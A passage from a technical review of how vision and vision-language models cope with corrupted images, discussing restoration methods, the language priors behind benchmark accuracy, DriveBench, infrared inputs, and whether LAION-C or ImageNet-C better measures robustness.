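Some of the blurred text may be impossible to read. Strong blur erases strokes only a few pixels wide, which a letter can depend on, while a dog remains recognizable from its larger features. Only a comparison with human readers, or with a better model, on the same images could show how much of this loss is permanent.

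The method did improve what the language model retains about the image. A test on 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs measured whether images with similar internal features belonged to the same class. In LLaVA, class information normally becomes harder to find in the early middle layers. The training removed this dip, with gains of up to 3.8 points in the middle layers and 2.4 at the final one. This supports the view that some information survives the encoder but then goes unused.

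### Restoring the picture first

*CLEAR* cleans up the picture before answering. It builds on Bagel, a 7-billion-parameter model that can both interpret and generate images. Bagel does not use image generation when answering questions about degraded images, so the researchers train it to do so in two stages.

Training begins with 24,000 examples, many of them with degraded images. If Bagel already answers correctly, the example shows a direct answer. Otherwise, it shows the model generating a cleaner version of the image before answering. Reinforcement learning on another 24,000 examples then rewards correct answers, and the model learns when restoration is worthwhile. The restored image goes to the language model as compressed internal features, without being turned into pixels and encoded again, so rewarding correct answers can also improve the restoration.

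The researchers report substantial gains on degraded images and strong performance on clean ones. They also found that the restored images looked better when training rewarded only correct answers and no longer required the images to match the originals.

Part of CLEAR's gain may come from training on corruptions similar to those in the test. The training examples use 16 types of degradation at three strengths, and so does MMD-Bench, the researchers' own test. ImageNet-C's designers discouraged this kind of overlap. The objection applies less to CLEAR's results on R-Bench, an existing test by other researchers. Bao and colleagues note that earlier restoration methods often worked well on some corruptions and poorly on others.

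Restoration also can't recover class information that the degraded image has lost. A generator fills gaps with details typical of its training images. This helps when the remaining evidence points to the right object, but otherwise the generator may produce a sharp picture of the wrong one.

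## What language contributes when the image is degraded

A model trained on a lot of text can use the fact that a tall structure at the end of a harbor wall is more often a lighthouse than a water tower. Such knowledge might make up for a poor image. Saxena and colleagues call it a central challenge to find out whether reasoning in language can compensate for degraded vision.

### Three ways to get the right answer

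An accuracy figure doesn't show how a model reached its right answers. It may have recovered what the degraded image shows, or guessed from the wording of the question and its options. It may also have guessed from what is usually true, giving the same answer every time. Bayes' rule separates the picture's part from the rest. For an answer $y$, a question $q$ and a degraded image $x'$,

$$p(y\mid x',q)\propto p(x'\mid y,q)\,p(y\mid q)$$

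The first factor is the evidence in the picture. The second is how likely the answer is before anyone looks at the picture, and knowledge from text helps estimate this.

Suppose a model must tell lighthouses from water towers, and nine in ten of the structures it sees are lighthouses. A clear photograph alone indicates the right answer 99% of the time, which is strong enough evidence to outweigh the 9-to-1 odds. In fog, the photograph indicates the right answer only two times in three. Evidence of 2 to 1 can't outweigh those odds, so the model is most accurate if it always answers "lighthouse". Knowing the odds raises its accuracy in fog from 67% to 90%, but it would also score 90% without the photograph, and it misidentifies every water tower.

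Two extra measurements give a rough split. Let $m$ be the score for always giving the most common answer, $n$ the model's accuracy without the image, and $a_c$ its accuracy under corruption $c$. Then

$$a_c=m+(n-m)+(a_c-n)$$

The three terms represent what is usually true, what the question reveals about the answer, and what the degraded image adds. In the harbor example, the last two terms are zero.

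### Accuracy without the picture

Saxena and colleagues measured $n$ by removing the images. These are averages over their nine models, calculated from the published figures for each model:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.2% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy without images | 41.5% | 24.0% |
| Visual gain (the difference) | 46.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Mean drop over 133 alterations | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
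| Drop as a share of visual gain | 5% | 9% |

Two-thirds of the MMMU-Pro score remains when the images are removed. Unless a corrupted image misleads the model, it can reduce only the third that images contribute, so drops on MMMU-Pro are small. As a share of the accuracy that images add, however, the loss is larger on MMMU-Pro than on the other benchmark. The small drops are therefore not evidence that language protects a model on questions that need reasoning.

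The same correction changes another of the paper's conclusions, that spatial changes such as flips harm perception far more than reasoning. Turning pictures upside down lowers accuracy by 10.3 points on MMBench and 4.2 on MMMU-Pro, but those drops are 22% of the visual gain on MMBench and 35% on MMMU-Pro. Color inversion does fit the paper's account, removing 22% of the visual gain on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro. Among MMMU-Pro's subjects, accuracy fell most in art and music, by 4.8 and 3.9 points, perhaps because questions about a painting or a musical score are hard to answer without seeing it.

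Qwen3-VL-4B has the smallest visual gain of the nine models on MMMU-Pro, which also helps explain why its average score there rose slightly under corruption. Corruption turned 2.4% of its answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right. When few answers depend on the image, corruption mostly reshuffles guesses, and the net change can be positive or negative. Molmo2-8B, with the next smallest gain, lost less than a tenth of a point on average.

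Qwen3-VL-4B does use the pictures for some questions, since the strongest warping and the strongest enlargement each lower its accuracy by slightly more than the pictures raise it. The excess is too small to establish that the corrupted pictures misled the model. If the excess is real, the model is using misleading detail in those pictures as evidence, whereas an ideal observer could ignore them and avoid the extra loss.

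### Reasoning before answering

If language can compensate for poor vision, letting a model reason more should reduce the loss of accuracy. Saxena and colleagues compared three modes for two Qwen3-VL models from 2025. In direct mode, the model answers with only a letter. In chain-of-thought mode, the same model is prompted to think step by step first. Thinking mode uses a separate version of the model trained to reason at length. The accuracy drops are in points, averaged over all 133 alterations.

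| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | Drop | MMMU-Pro, clean | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| 4B, chain of thought | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| 4B, thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| 8B, chain of thought | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| 8B, thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, corruption reduced accuracy more when models reasoned first than when they answered directly. The thinking models are still the better choice for corrupted images. On MMMU-Pro, the 8B thinking model averages 46.2% accuracy under corruption, compared with 34.7% for direct answers.

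The most likely explanation is that reasoning lets a model work out answers from diagrams when it would otherwise have to guess, so its score can fall further when the diagram is unclear. The strongest enlargement lowered the 8B thinking model's MMMU-Pro score by 23.1 points. If an enlarged picture is no worse than no picture, pictures must add at least 23 points to this model's score, twice the 11.4 they add in direct mode. Testing the thinking models without images would check this. Another possible cause is the 8,192-token limit on a thinking model's reply, since a confusing picture could lead to reasoning that reaches the limit before the model gives an answer.

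### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of models staying accurate for the wrong reason. Its test set, DriveBench, has 1,261 questions about 200 street scenes filmed from a car. Perception questions ask, for example, whether a given vehicle is turning left, going ahead or turning right. Prediction questions ask what the driver should notice next, planning questions ask which actions are safe, and behavior questions ask how the car itself is steering and how fast it is going.

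The 12 models are GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Phi, Oryx and Qwen series, and two models trained on driving data, DriveLM and Dolphins. They date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Each model answered the questions with clear images, with each of 15 corruptions applied, and with every image replaced by a black one. The fog is a cloud-like layer over the picture, the rain is a set of blurred streaks, and the motion blur follows a straight line. Other corruptions imitate water on the lens, failed cameras and transmission errors.

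These are accuracies on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions:

| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Motion blur | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 61.0% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 59.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 59.0% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
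| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 44.0% | 55.0% | 53.5% | 34.5% |
| InternVL2 | 56.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 17.5% |

The human figures come from only 15 scenes, so each answer is worth almost seven percentage points. Even so, the drop in fog from 14 correct answers to five is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o scored 61% in the same fog, but it did about as well with a black image, so its score isn't evidence that it could make out the foggy scenes.

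LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time, which is right for half of these questions, so $m$ is 50% even though Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the data. GPT-4o scored 59.5% without a picture, nearly ten points higher, probably because the questions identify each object by camera and position in the frame. For example, a car near the middle of the rear camera's view is probably following and therefore going ahead.

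The choice of questions may have made such guessing easier. Xie and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o could answer, reasoning that the picture must then contain enough visual cues. But if GPT-4o was answering from the coordinates, this selection would have favored questions whose coordinates reveal the answer.

By contrast, the accuracy of InternVL2 and Phi-3 collapses without an image, and Qwen2-VL 72B also fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. These drops suggest that the models use the images, but their scores on clean images are at most ten points above the score from always answering "going ahead". A model would show the same pattern if it answered "going ahead" for most visible scenes and declined to answer when the image was black. Accuracy without the image can therefore be misleading unless readers also know the score from always giving the most common answer.

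The behavior questions are even less informative about robustness. GPT-4o answered 25.5% of them correctly with clear images, which is about chance for four options, so it had no above-chance accuracy for fog to reduce. Qwen2-VL 72B did better with black images (36.5%) than with clear ones (23.0%), perhaps because its usual guess changed to an answer that was correct more often.

Open-ended answers make the problem even harder to see. GPT-3.5 graded them out of 100 using written information, without seeing the pictures. GPT-4o's planning answers averaged 75.8 with clear images, 75.4 with corrupted images and 73.2 with black images. In one case, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign in a clear picture and scored 43. With no picture, it guessed that the object was probably a pedestrian or something stationary, advised slowing down, and scored 77. Cautious general advice suits most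 traffic scenes, so it earns marks regardless of image quality.

### Naming the corruption in the prompt

Xie and colleagues also reworded the questions to mention the corruption, with phrases such as "in the snowy day". Most models then scored lower. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points:

| Model | Fog | Rain | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −9.0 | −6.0 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | −9.5 | −11.0 | −7.4 |
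| LLaVA-NeXT | −14.0 | −18.5 | −24.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

The replies expressed more uncertainty, and some stated that the image was not good enough to tell. The scoring counts such replies as wrong, so a model can score lower because it reports uncertainty instead of guessing. A warning that the camera image is unusable is more useful to a driver than a lucky guess. The new wording could also have caused part of the drop. Asking the reworded questions about clear images would show how much.

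LLaVA-1.5 13B's answers barely changed, although when Xie and colleagues asked it which corruption was present, it answered correctly for 79.8% of the images with motion or zoom blur. Its image features evidently carry information about the blur, but that information had little effect on its answers about traffic. With blurred images, GPT-4o tended to predict that the car was driving fast. That would be a sensible inference from real motion blur, but software had added this blur regardless of the car's speed.

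### Why better prompts do little for CLIP

A contrastive model uses language only through its class descriptions. Maharana and colleagues tested four CLIP encoders on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at severity level 5, using a range of prompts suited to the task, and found that average accuracy hardly changed with the choice of prompt.

Tailoring the prompt to each picture achieved little more. The TPT method makes 63 random crops of a picture, keeps the 10% of views on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the prompt to make their combined prediction more certain. It raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 24.5% to 24.9%, less than 1% of the accuracy lost to corruption. Under Gaussian noise, it lowered accuracy from 11.2% to 8.5%.

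Geometry explains much of this. CLIP prefers class $c$ to class $d$ when the image embedding $v$ satisfies

$$v\cdot(z_c-z_d)>0$$

where $z_c$ and $z_d$ are the text embeddings, scaled to length 1. Suppose that adding "in fog" to every class name adds the same vector $f$ to every text embedding. Then

$$v\cdot\big((z_c+f)-(z_d+f)\big)=v\cdot(z_c-z_d)$$

and the new words cancel out. In practice they don't cancel exactly, because the text encoder responds a little differently to each name and the embeddings have to be rescaled, but most of the effect disappears.

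A prompt that changes the text embeddings of the classes by different amounts moves the boundaries between those classes. This can correct a bias, for example if fog pushes every image toward "water tower", but it can't restore a distinction that the image encoder has lost. CLIP computes the text embeddings without using the image, so they contain nothing about the particular scene. If foggy lighthouses and foggy water towers have the same image embeddings, no prompt can separate them. Adapting the text encoder has the same limit unless the image encoder changes as well.

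Generative models are more flexible because they can use the same image features differently for each question, but they too depend on the features the encoder produces.

### Infrared as a second input

Unlike language, a second sensor can supply a new measurement of the same scene. *DUALVISION*, by Majeedi, Ruan and colleagues, adds an infrared photograph to the color photograph. Long-wave infrared cameras record heat, so a person remains visible in the dark and often in haze.

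The method takes two aligned photographs, one color and one infrared, and uses CLIP's image encoder to describe each as 576 patches. For each color patch, it gathers information from the infrared patches near the same position, first within a radius of one patch, then two, then three. It adds this information to the color patch, so the language model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, receives 576 patches instead of 1,152. Majeedi and colleagues trained the system on about 25,000 image pairs with 204,000 questions and answers. They degraded the color image a quarter of the time to encourage the model to rely on infrared when the color image is poor.

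Their test has 500 yes-or-no questions, each about a different pair of images. It degrades the color image with blur, darkness or fog at four strengths and leaves the infrared image intact. The fog is a flat, light-gray layer, with an opacity of 97% at the top level, so it resembles extreme contrast loss more than ImageNet-C's clouds. LLaVA-1.5 without any image scored 48.8%, about the same as tossing a coin. These are the results with images, at the highest strength of each corruption:

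| Model and input | Clear | Blur | Darkness | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, color only, no extra training | 82.5% | 63.0% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, both, no extra training | 81.2% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, both, no extra training | 86.6% | 58.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, infrared only, trained | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, both, trained | 87.2% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
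| DualVision, both | 88.4% | 82.6% | 86.6% | 80.8% |

A second sensor helps only if the model can use it. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, fell to 56.2% in the thickest fog even though its infrared image stayed intact. Most of LLaVA-1.5's improvement comes from training, and DualVision's way of combining the images adds only one or two points. Its main advantage is that it needs half as many image patches.

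The table probably overstates what infrared contributes. The color-only model had no extra training, whereas DualVision was trained on degraded images. That training alone added 6.5 points under the strongest blur, and a color-only model might have gained from it too. Majeedi and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the infrared image perfect is an idealization. Real fog weakens infrared somewhat, and camera shake can blur both images.

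The infrared-only score of 77.8% raises another doubt, because it suggests that the model may have learned during training which answers are likely from a question's wording. Most of the published example questions ask about color, such as whether the bins are green, and a heat image doesn't record color. The 48.8% baseline can't rule this out because it comes from LLaVA-1.5 before training, so the test without images has to use the trained model.

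An extra input $R$ can help when it contains information about the answer that the degraded image and the question lack:

$$I(Y;R\mid X',Q)>0$$

An infrared image can show whether someone is standing in the fog, but not the color of their coat. General knowledge can't provide either detail, because it is the same whatever is in front of the camera. Text can provide such details if it comes from the scene, such as a radar reading or a witness's description. DriveBench's text included object positions that someone had identified in the clear images, which is partly why models could answer without using the image.

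### When stable accuracy is evidence of sight

The Qwen3-VL models score 48 points higher on MMBench with pictures than without them, and strong JPEG compression lowered their scores by only 0.3 points. The compressed images must therefore still have provided nearly all the information the models needed. GPT-4o's score on DriveBench also held steady in fog, but this doesn't show that the foggy images were still useful, because even clear-weather images did not raise its score.

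Even the JPEG result doesn't show that language compensated for the image damage, since the image encoder may have been robust to the compression. A test of language's contribution would have to hold the encoder's output fixed and show that a more capable language model answers more accurately from the same damaged features, without also scoring higher on the questions alone.

A simpler precaution is to ask each question about two pictures that require opposite answers. A model that ignores the pictures will get exactly one of the two right, regardless of what it has learned about traffic or harbors. If a model still gets both right in fog more often than random guessing would, it is using what the pictures show.

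## Whether common corruptions are still unfamiliar to models trained on web images

The advice not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions was easy to follow when models were trained on ImageNet's own photographs. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) described the test's corruptions as ones that "cannot be found on the ImageNet training set". CLIP and its successors learn from hundreds of millions or more images from the web, where people post plenty of blurred, grainy and foggy pictures.

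Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this undermines the test. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A test of generalization needs corruptions that the model did not see in training.
- Web training images already contain blur, noise, fog and compression damage.
- A high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect exposure to the corruptions, and not an ability to handle new ones.

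The suspicion that models trained on web images have already seen the kinds of images used to test their robustness dates back to at least 2021. That year, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* reported that pretraining on Instagram pictures cut a network's error on artistic renditions of objects by more than 30 percentage points, and noted that such renditions are common on Instagram.

### Six artificial distortions

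Li and colleagues built a replacement test, named after LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They sorted 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied six distortions to each photograph at five levels, producing 131,040 images. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the five levels. Random guessing would score about 6%.

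| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another picture of similar color | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the color channels | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
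| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other pictures | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The human figures come from 19 students in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 pictures in two runs of 300, with one kind of distortion per run, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each distortion had about six runs, so "best person" means the best of roughly six people.

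The best model overall, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best people on each distortion averaged 55.2%, and people in general averaged 47.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. The models' lead comes almost entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model score within five points of each other.

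Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues suspect that models classify such pictures from what is left of the background, so the models' advantage probably doesn't come from recognizing the object better. People and models also make different mistakes. Their agreement reached only about 0.4 on a scale where 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

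To check that the distorted pictures were still solvable, the researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model, ViT-H, on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. On vertical lines at the highest level, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, falling from 99.8% to 99.2%. (The published gains for shapes and stickers are less certain, because the figures for separate levels don't average to the totals.)

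The pictures therefore keep most of the information needed to sort them into 16 categories. The experiment also shows how much training on distorted pictures can help when the distortions match the test exactly and every picture is labelled correctly. Web data meets neither condition, and the question is how much its weaker form of exposure helps.

### Corrupted pictures in the training data

Some web training images show common corruptions. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts, and easily found pictures resembling all four families of corruption. Such a search can't show how many of these pictures there are or how badly damaged they are. People post hazy landscapes and action shots with a little motion blur, but they have much less reason to post a photograph that has lost 95% of its contrast, as images have at level 5 of ImageNet-C's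 contrast corruption.

Captions also affect what a model learns about corruptions. A picture that turns up in a search for "fog" probably has a caption about fog, which may teach CLIP what fog looks like without teaching it to recognize a lighthouse through the fog. Even learning what fog looks like isn't automatic. Udandarao et al., in *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models*, found that larger contrastive models were only slightly better at identifying a picture's type, as opposed to its subject. Fine-tuning on captions that mention the type helped considerably. Newer models can name some distortions. In the examples that *DistortBench* (2026) presents, all five models identify strong Gaussian blur. But models often choose the wrong severity for mild distortions.

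Maharana and colleagues suggest that CLIP may lose so much accuracy because its pretraining did not prepare the image encoder for these corruptions, which is almost the opposite of the exposure argument. The two explanations are compatible if web images are often mildly corrupted but rarely severely, but neither group measured how often either level of corruption appeared in CLIP's training data.

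ImageNet also contains corrupted images. Its photographs come from the web too and are stored as JPEG files, so networks trained on it had already seen compression damage and presumably some blur. The two kinds of training data differ in how much corruption they contain.

### Difficulty and feature distance as evidence

Li and colleagues also infer from models' lower accuracy on LAION-C that it is probably further from the training data than ImageNet-C. They tested 58 models on both test sets, using the same 16 categories. As the corruptions got stronger, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C, but it was much lower on LAION-C and fell more sharply.

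This is weak evidence, because LAION-C's designers deliberately made it hard, setting the top level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B model scored no better than chance. Networks without web-scale training also do badly on it. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9% on LAION-C, with 16 categories. The older ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested averaged 39.0% on ImageNet-C, with 1,000 classes, even though it was less accurate on clean images. Both test sets should be unfamiliar to such networks, so LAION-C must be harder for some other reason.

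Models can also handle an unfamiliar distortion well. The web has few photographs overlaid with a luminance checkerboard, yet a fine-tuned CLIP model classified 98.6% of such images correctly. Enlarged low-resolution pictures are common online, but upsampling lowered accuracy more than any other alteration Saxena and colleagues tested.

The remaining evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the image embeddings of two collections. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mean embeddings, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the entries of the embeddings vary together within each collection, then

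$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. But it was measured with a CLIP encoder, so it grows whenever a distortion disturbs CLIP's features, even if the training data included similar pictures. The distance is therefore partly a measure of difficulty. It also depends on the subjects of the photographs, and the distance for clean ImageNet photographs would show how much of the 40 is due to subject matter.

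FID also compares whole collections, so it can miss a small share of similar pictures. If foggy photographs went from 0% to 1% of a training collection, the collection's mean would move 1% of the way toward the mean of a foggy test set, and the first term of the formula would shrink by only about 2%.

A share that small can be enough to lower a model's error on corrupted pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on mixtures of pictures with impulse noise and pictures with motion blur, then tested them on pictures with impulse noise. As noisy pictures became rarer in training, the distance between the averages of the training and test pictures grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost no noisy pictures were left.

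A distance of 40 therefore can't show whether LAION contains enough foggy images to help models trained on it. LAION-C may not be entirely new to those models either, despite its distance of 70, because photomosaics and glitch art both exist on the web. The code for its glitched pictures was inspired by a public program for making them.

### Why ImageNet-C looks nearly solved for some models

Li and colleagues say scores on older benchmarks such as ImageNet-C are saturating, which is hard to reconcile with CLIP's accuracy of 25% to 40% at level 5. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a similarly low average of 25.7% for zero-shot CLIP. The two sets of results differ in at least three ways.

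Accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes. ViT-H correctly identifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs among 1,000 classes and 99.8% among the 16 categories. The 16 categories don't distinguish dog breeds, so mistaking a terrier for a spaniel counts as an error only in the 1,000-class test.

The web-trained classifiers in the LAION-C comparison had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet's photographs and labels. After such fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 88.3% on clean images, about 15 points higher than its zero-shot score of 73.0% in the tests by Bao and colleagues.

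The results also differ in severity, since CLIP's 25% to 40% is for level 5 alone, whereas the claim of saturation rests on results across all five levels. Nobody has yet separated these effects by running zero-shot CLIP on the 16-category version at every level, but together they could plausibly explain the gap.

An accuracy of 60% is far from the best possible score when the task is to tell dogs from boats and one of the models gets 99.8% right on clean pictures. The 58 models include old and small ones that lower the average, so "saturated" describes the strongest fine-tuned classifiers better than the whole group, and it doesn't describe zero-shot CLIP at all.

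### Training on look-alike corruptions

Mintun and colleagues studied the exposure to corruptions that researchers create through augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training pictures. They showed that excluding a test's corruptions from training isn't enough to keep the test fair. One of their training schemes overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which looks rather like motion blur. Networks trained this way did much better on motion blur, though none had trained on it, while color changes brought no gain.

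To measure the resemblance, they described each alteration $t$ by the average change $f(t)$ that it causes in a network's features. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest alteration $a$ in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ from the scheme:

$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

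Because the distance is a minimum, a few similar training pictures are enough to make it small. The researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions but poor for brightness, so resemblance to the training pictures doesn't fully explain the error.

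They then made a second ImageNet test using the ten corruptions, out of 30 new ones, that differed most from ImageNet-C's. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. This matching, which LAION-C lacks, separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. The last column below is calculated from the published errors.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Share of the advantage over ordinary training that remains |
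|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| ANT (noise learned to be difficult) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| AugMix (mixtures of altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| WSL (pretraining on web pictures) | 38.1% | 39.2% | 93% |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage, which suggests that much of its ImageNet-C score came from training on noise similar to the test's. ANT had been slightly ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C but fell behind it here. That agrees with what Kar and colleagues found when they switched to depth-aware corruptions.

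The last row is most relevant to the exposure argument. WSL is a ResNeXt-101 network pretrained on 3.5 billion weakly labelled Instagram pictures, so by that argument its ImageNet-C score should be inflated. Yet it kept nearly all of its 20-point advantage when the corruptions changed. WSL is much bigger than the ResNet-50 behind the ordinary result, which probably explains part of its lead on both tests. Exposure could still have a modest effect, since WSL did 1.1 points worse on the new corruptions, while four other robust networks ranged from 3.4 points better to 0.1 points worse. The new corruptions are also adapted from filters and noise patterns available online, so Instagram pictures may include some of them.

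Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C scores was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. Li and colleagues emphasize the other 17%, but if ImageNet-C scores came mainly from exposure to its corruptions in training, they should be a poor guide to performance on distortions that no model has seen. However, size and clean accuracy may drive both scores, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about robustness to corruption itself.

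### Removing similar pictures from CLIP's training

The most direct way to test the effect of exposure is to remove images of the relevant kind from the training data and retrain the model. Two studies did this for drawings and other artistic renditions, and their results appear at first to conflict.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with training data made up of 200 million LAION pictures and ImageNet's training set. For each sketch in a test set, they removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet training picture was. Removing these 8.3 million pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%, so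 close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Many other drawings remained, however. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed renditions altogether in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs. A CLIP model trained on these scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, although the two did about equally well on photographs. Using the classifiers, they also found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in an earlier training set, which had been pruned against six test sets at once, were renditions.

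Together, the studies suggest that CLIP can recognize a sketch of a particular dog without having trained on one, as long as its training data included other sketches. If fog works the same way, CLIP can recognize a lighthouse in fog without having trained on foggy photographs of lighthouses, but it needs to have trained on foggy photographs of something. This would support a limited form of the exposure argument, and it would fit Mintun and colleagues' finding that training on even a few similar pictures helps considerably.

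Whether the same is true of fog is a guess, because neither study removed blurred, noisy or foggy photographs or tested on ImageNet-C. A slightly hazy photograph is much more like an ordinary photograph than a sketch is, so a model might depend less on having similar images in its training data. The experiment would also be harder to run for fog, because researchers would have to decide how much haze makes a photograph foggy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for other kinds of shift, but acknowledge that some will be difficult to define.

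Other work also suggests that the content of the training data matters more than its quantity. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that a classifier trained on Flickr pictures, with hardly any use of language, had effective robustness close to CLIP's, which suggests that the robustness comes from the pictures. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They counted how often six kinds of alteration, one of them ImageNet-C's corruptions, turned a right answer into a wrong one. A tenfold increase in data lowered that rate by only about 3 points on average, compared with about 13 for a tenfold increase in model size. The two estimates partly capture the same improvement, because larger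 models tend to be trained on more data.

The small effect of data volume is consistent with the idea that models learn to handle corruptions by seeing them in training. If a few foggy pictures are enough, a collection of a billion images already contains them, and nine billion more would add little.

### Handling new corruptions and working in fog

The exposure argument is about what a score is evidence of. Suppose one model has trained on many foggy photographs and gets 70% right in fog, and another has never seen fog and gets 60%. The second result is better evidence that a model can handle something new. But a harbor authority that has to identify ships in fog should still choose the first model, provided that the test's fog resembles the harbor's, because it needs accuracy in fog regardless of how the model acquired it.

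LAION-C's distortions are useful for studying generalization because cameras don't produce them, but this also means LAION-C can't replace ImageNet-C as a guide to performance in bad weather. A model's accuracy on images distorted with vertical lines doesn't directly measure its accuracy in rain. Similarly, if a model had learned fog from examples, its accuracy in fog would be little evidence of how well it handles vertical lines.

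Whether a model has trained on similar corruptions matters in practice when nobody can list in advance the conditions it will face. A harbor camera may develop a failing sensor or get salt on its lens. If the model's score in fog came from training on foggy pictures, that score is weak evidence of how it will handle salt, and Patch Gaussian shows how little of an advantage can remain after such a change. It therefore makes sense to test on corruptions unlike the ones the model probably trained on, and to report those results separately from the fog results.

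## What a corruption score says about reliability in use

Suppose a harbor authority wants software to name the ships in its camera images, and one model has scored well on a corruption test. To conclude that the model will be reliable at the harbor, the authority has to add three assumptions to the score:

- Simulated fog, rain and blur affect the model much as real ones do.
- The test's average gives each condition about the weight it has at the harbor.
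- When the model fails, its confidence or its reply gives some sign of it.

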